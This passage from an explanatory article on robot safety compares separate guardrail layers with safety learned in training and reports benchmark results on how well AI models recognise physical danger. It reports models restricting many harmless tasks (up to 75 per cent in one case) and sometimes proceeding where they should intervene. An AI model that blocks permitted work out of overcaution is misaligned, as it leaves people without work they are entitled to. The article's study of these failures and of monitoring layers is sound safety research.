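| System 0 | Handles balance, contact and coordination | 1,000 | 1 mm |

System 0 runs as fast as the reflex loops on research arms. But it is also a learned model, so its speed doesn't make it an independent check on the other two. A controller that has learned to resist every push could press harder against a trapped person within a millisecond.

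*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar division of work at Google DeepMind. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes, and a second model converts images and language into motor commands.

### A layer the model can't switch off

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that safety needs its own layer outside the learned models. They want two kinds of check because neither is enough alone. A safety filter can keep an arm away from a person but can't detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous. A language model might detect the danger but is too slow to prevent a collision.

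In their design, monitors check the output of the robot's perception, planning and control, and pass warnings to two gates:

- The **decision gate** checks each plan before the robot carries it out. If the plan is to put a hot pan on a wooden table, the gate can reject it and request a new plan or ask the user.
- The **action gate** checks each command just before it reaches the motors. It can change or block the command, for example with a control barrier function.

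Every plan and command has to pass through the gates, so the learned models can't bypass them. The lowest layer can override all the others, unlike in Brooks's subsumption architecture, which gave higher layers priority over lower ones.

Kim and colleagues also want the guardrail to share no parameters or training goals, and as little training data as possible, with the models it checks. Engineers could then test and update it separately, and whatever caused an error in the robot's model would be less likely to cause one in the guardrail.

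Suppose the robot's model proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 tasks, and the model acting as the decision gate misses 1 dangerous plan in 20. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If half the dangerous plans come from a blind spot that both models share, one gets through about every 1,900 tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which can arise even with models from different companies because they may have learned from much the same data.

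They give the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. Their monitors set a forbidden zone around the child with a radius of 1 m, instead of the 0.3 m that would be enough for an ordinary collision. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. The decision gate steps in only if the action gate can't keep that distance. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its hand and the child still approaching.

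This is a better reaction than freezing, but the zone is the right size only if the robot has already recognised the hot pan and the child. Kim and colleagues expect the decision gate to be slow sometimes, and suggest that the action gate act cautiously in the meantime. They support their proposal with arguments and worked scenarios, which don't show how often the gates would fail.

A separate safety layer also has to suit a robot that balances. In Wang and colleagues' humanoid, hiding the reflex from the policy stopped the policy from working against it and even led the policy to reinforce it slightly. A humanoid's safety layer can therefore override the policy, but the policy needs to be trained with that layer.

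### Training the policy to be safe

The opposing view is that safe behaviour should come from the model's training, as it largely does in chatbots. The main advantage of training is that the robot can look for a safe way to finish the job, whereas a gate can reject a plan but can't produce a better one.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes a related objection to guardrails that only block actions. In a home, danger may develop while the robot is carrying out a harmless instruction. If a towel slides onto a lit stove, stopping the robot does nothing about the fire.

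In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. They then tested the models on single images and on sequences of images from robot tasks. A decision counted as correct only if the model chose the right kind of response, identified the hazard and proposed a workable action. The table gives the results for the larger model.

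| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, single images | 37.3% | 52.2% |
| Correct decisions, sequences | 13.1% | 27.4% |
| Went ahead when it should have intervened, single images | 64.7% | 7.0% |
| Went ahead when it should have intervened, sequences | 23.2% | 0% |
| Restricted a harmless task, single images | 1.9% | 17.4% |
| Restricted a harmless task, sequences | 47.4% | 71.9% |

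The trained model did well on single images, missing far fewer dangers while still letting most harmless tasks proceed. The zero for sequences is less impressive, because a model that restricted every task would also score zero. The trained model also handed over to a person in 55.6 per cent of the failures it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 per cent.

Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the task rather than from the scene. When Cui and colleagues gave the trained model only the text of each single-image task, it made 33.7 per cent of its decisions correctly, compared with 3.2 per cent when they gave it only the image. A robot that relies heavily on the wording of a request could miss a child who walks in after the request.

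These tests also end with a written decision, which a robot still has to turn into movement. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) examines how three learned policies respond as a scene becomes dangerous. Their internal signals changed as the harm approached, most clearly in the parts that process images and language. But on one set of scenes, all three policies mostly began by moving towards the danger, and two of the three did so on another set. This may be partly because the robot had to handle the dangerous object. Even so, a policy's internal signals can change as danger approaches without the robot pulling back.

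Kim and colleagues object that if the training fails in a new situation, nothing can block the model's commands to the motors. This is a strong argument for a separate reflex wherever a simple sensor can detect the danger. The argument is weaker where only another learned model could detect the danger, because that model may fail in the same situation.

### G2-Nav's reflex zone

*G2-Nav* combines a simple reflex with a slow learned model. As the robot drives among pedestrians, a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, picks out the people and objects that matter. It scores most of them from 1 to 5 by how much danger they pose, and gives −1 to someone worth following through a crowd. Software turns the scores into a map of penalties and looks for a path with a low total penalty.

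The model took an average of 1.5 seconds to answer on a local computer. The robot's onboard computer wasn't powerful enough to run it, so the live tests used an online model that took 4 seconds. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the robot could travel 4 metres while waiting.

The reflex zone covers this gap. It is 0.8 m wide and as long as the distance the robot travels in 1.5 seconds. The zone curves with the robot's path, and the software ignores laser readings from any object it is already tracking, such as a fence.

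The reflex adds a large penalty to that part of the map, and the path planner then has to avoid the area. Because the reflex doesn't command the brakes directly, it is more like a heavily weighted vote in DAMN than a veto. It also depends on learned detectors for its list of tracked objects. If they mistook a person for part of the fence, the reflex would not respond to that person, although the ordinary obstacle map would still contain the laser readings.

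The trigger rate was about 3 an hour on recorded drives, based on 18 events, and about 20 an hour in live use, based on 10 events. These counts are small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The true live rate could be from about 10 to 40 an hour, while the recorded rate was probably no higher than 5.

In the recordings, a person steered the robot and could keep it away from people before they entered the zone. *G2-Nav* attributes the difference to the robot having only its onboard sensors when it drove itself. The live tests also took place in a crowded corridor with a different robot, so self-driving may not explain the whole difference.

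A designer who tests a reflex only on recordings of careful human driving may therefore badly underestimate how often the robot will need it. If every trigger in *G2-Nav* was a real hazard and the reflex failed on one in every 1,000, it would fail about every 330 hours at 3 hazards an hour, but every 50 hours at 20 hazards an hour.

In the live tests, a supervisor never had to intervene during the complete system's six runs, compared with between 2 and 24 times for each of the five other methods. But the group didn't run the robot live without the reflex, so these tests can't show how much the reflex contributed. On the recordings, the planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's without it. In one case, the reflex called for braking when someone ran past, but the driver carried on. That may have been a false stop or sensible caution.

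### Harms without a physical signature

Reflexes like this one respond to distance and speed, and touch reflexes respond to force. Some harms involve no unusual distance, speed or force. The table compares three cases.

| Danger | Signal the robot needs | Time to get the signal | Right reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm swings at someone's head | Distance to the head and speed of the arm | About 10 ms for a fast sensor, longer for a camera | Brake before contact |
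| A robot hands over the wrong medicine | Identity of the medicine and the patient, and the prescription | Probably under a second with barcodes, or several seconds with a large model | Keep hold of the medicine and ask a nurse |
| A robot stops while supporting a patient | Load on the arms, the patient's posture and a place to sit | Milliseconds for the load, possibly seconds for the rest | Keep supporting the patient, lower them slowly and call for help |

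The swinging arm is the only case that suits an ordinary safety reflex. Even there, the reflex needs the distance signal, because a reaction that starts on contact comes too late to reduce the first blow to the head.

A reflex triggered by force or speed cannot detect that a robot is handing over the wrong medicine, because the forces and speeds are the same as for the right one. The robot can wait several seconds before it lets go, so the check for the right medicine belongs in the decision gate. A barcode check would probably be safer than a large model's judgement, because it only has to match the medicine to the prescription and engineers can test it thoroughly. It would not catch a doctor's mistake in the prescription.

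Stopping the robot does not help someone who already has the wrong pill in their mouth. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) includes a case, based on a real hospital report, in which a three-year-old had a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The suggested reaction is to tell the grandmother at once. A robot that froze instead would be safe by the standards for collisions, but the child might still swallow the pill.

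Supporting a patient is harder because the usual reactions to the physical signal are wrong. Going limp worked well when an arm had trapped a hand, but it would drop a patient. An unsupported body falls about 44 cm in the first 0.3 seconds, so a model that needs 1.5 seconds to choose a response can't do so in time once the fall has started.

The planner therefore has to choose the reaction in advance, when the robot takes the patient's weight. A force sensor could confirm the choice within milliseconds, because a patient resting on the arms pushes them down, while someone trapped underneath pushes them up. Direction helps less with sideways forces, because a patient leaning against the arm and a person pinned to a wall can produce much the same reading.

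### How well models recognise danger

The benchmark from Cui and colleagues, published in November 2026, tests whether a model can recognise dangerous situations and choose a suitable response. It has 1,092 tasks with single images and 540 with image sequences, set in places such as homes, factories and clinics. An AI video generator produced the images because staging the dangers would have been unsafe or impractical.

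The model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question or continue with precautions. In the sequences it can also correct a failure or call for a person. The best of the sixteen existing models was Claude Opus 5.5, which made a completely correct decision on 56.1 per cent of the single images and 61.5 per cent of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 per cent on the single images.

Many of the best model's errors were in the details of the response, so these scores don't mean that it overlooks danger almost half the time. It went ahead when it should have intervened in only 4.6 per cent of cases with single images and 3.4 per cent with sequences. But it also restricted 49.2 per cent of the harmless tasks with single images and 42.1 per cent with sequences. As with a force threshold, higher sensitivity can bring more false stops. On single images, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer dangers, 1.2 per cent,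 but restricted 75.4 per cent of the harmless tasks.

A miss rate of 3.4 per cent is about 1 in 29. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower, though generated images may leave out some of the glare and clutter in a real robot's camera images.

Some false stops happen because models mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, asked several models to judge unusualness and danger separately and found that the models often classified odd things as hazards. A robot run by such a model might stop for a teddy bear on a workbench. If it relies on oddness as a sign of danger, it might also overlook a kettle near the edge of a kitchen table, because the kettle looks normal.

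A model can also give a correct answer based on the wrong evidence. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) tests how well three open models rate the danger to people near a robot. Without extra training, all three performed close to a random baseline. Models that rated the danger correctly were no better at locating the person in the image. A safety engineer would have good reason to distrust such a rating, because the model might be relying on the background and fail in another room.

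### Using a model's judgement as a reflex

A model's judgement can work as a reflex only if it comes in time. Jindal and colleagues showed models videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds.

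That was in 2025, and models have improved since. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer model identifies key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show a decline. An error of almost a second is still large for a safety reflex.

The model's response time is a separate problem. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a robot that reacted in 0.1 seconds had to start stopping when a person was 1.09 m away. With the 1.5-second delay of *G2-Nav*'s local model, that distance would be 4.7 m. With the 4-second delay of the online model, it would be 11.2 m, which is longer than most rooms. A smaller model can answer faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller models generally recognised danger less well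 and that extra reasoning time, which would make a reflex too slow, improved the results.

A slow model could still help if it gave a warning several seconds ahead. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models on 34,912 frames from recorded robot drives. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL often gave better early warnings. A developer who chose a monitor by its classification score alone could therefore pick the wrong one. No model can give much warning of someone who steps out from behind a closed door.

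Certifying a learned model is at least as hard as making it fast enough. In the earlier example, a camera system that missed 1 approach in 10,000 missed too many, whereas the best model on the EmbodiSafety sequences missed 1 danger in 29. An online model also depends on a network connection, and any update to the model could invalidate earlier tests and any outside assessment under the EU's machinery regulation.

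Hansen and Xu, writing for Google DeepMind, report that its new model, ER 2, halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The two statements are compatible if a certified scanner can also stop the robot, but a customer who relied on the model alone would be ignoring the company's warning.

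For now, the most defensible use of such a model is to tighten the limits of a simpler reflex. When the model recognises a child near a hot pan, it could lower the robot's top speed or enlarge the forbidden zone, but it could never raise the speed above its certified maximum or shrink the zone below its certified minimum. If the model failed or the connection dropped, the ordinary reflex would still work, and a mistaken warning would usually only delay the robot's work.

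This arrangement needs a reaction that is safe whenever the model's confidence is low. Slowing down is usually safe, but a robot supporting a patient has no such reaction. If it holds on, it can hurt a patient whose chest its arm is squeezing, and if it lets go, the patient can fall. Until someone shows that a model can reliably tell a patient who is falling from one who is being squeezed, a nurse needs to stay close enough to take the patient's weight.
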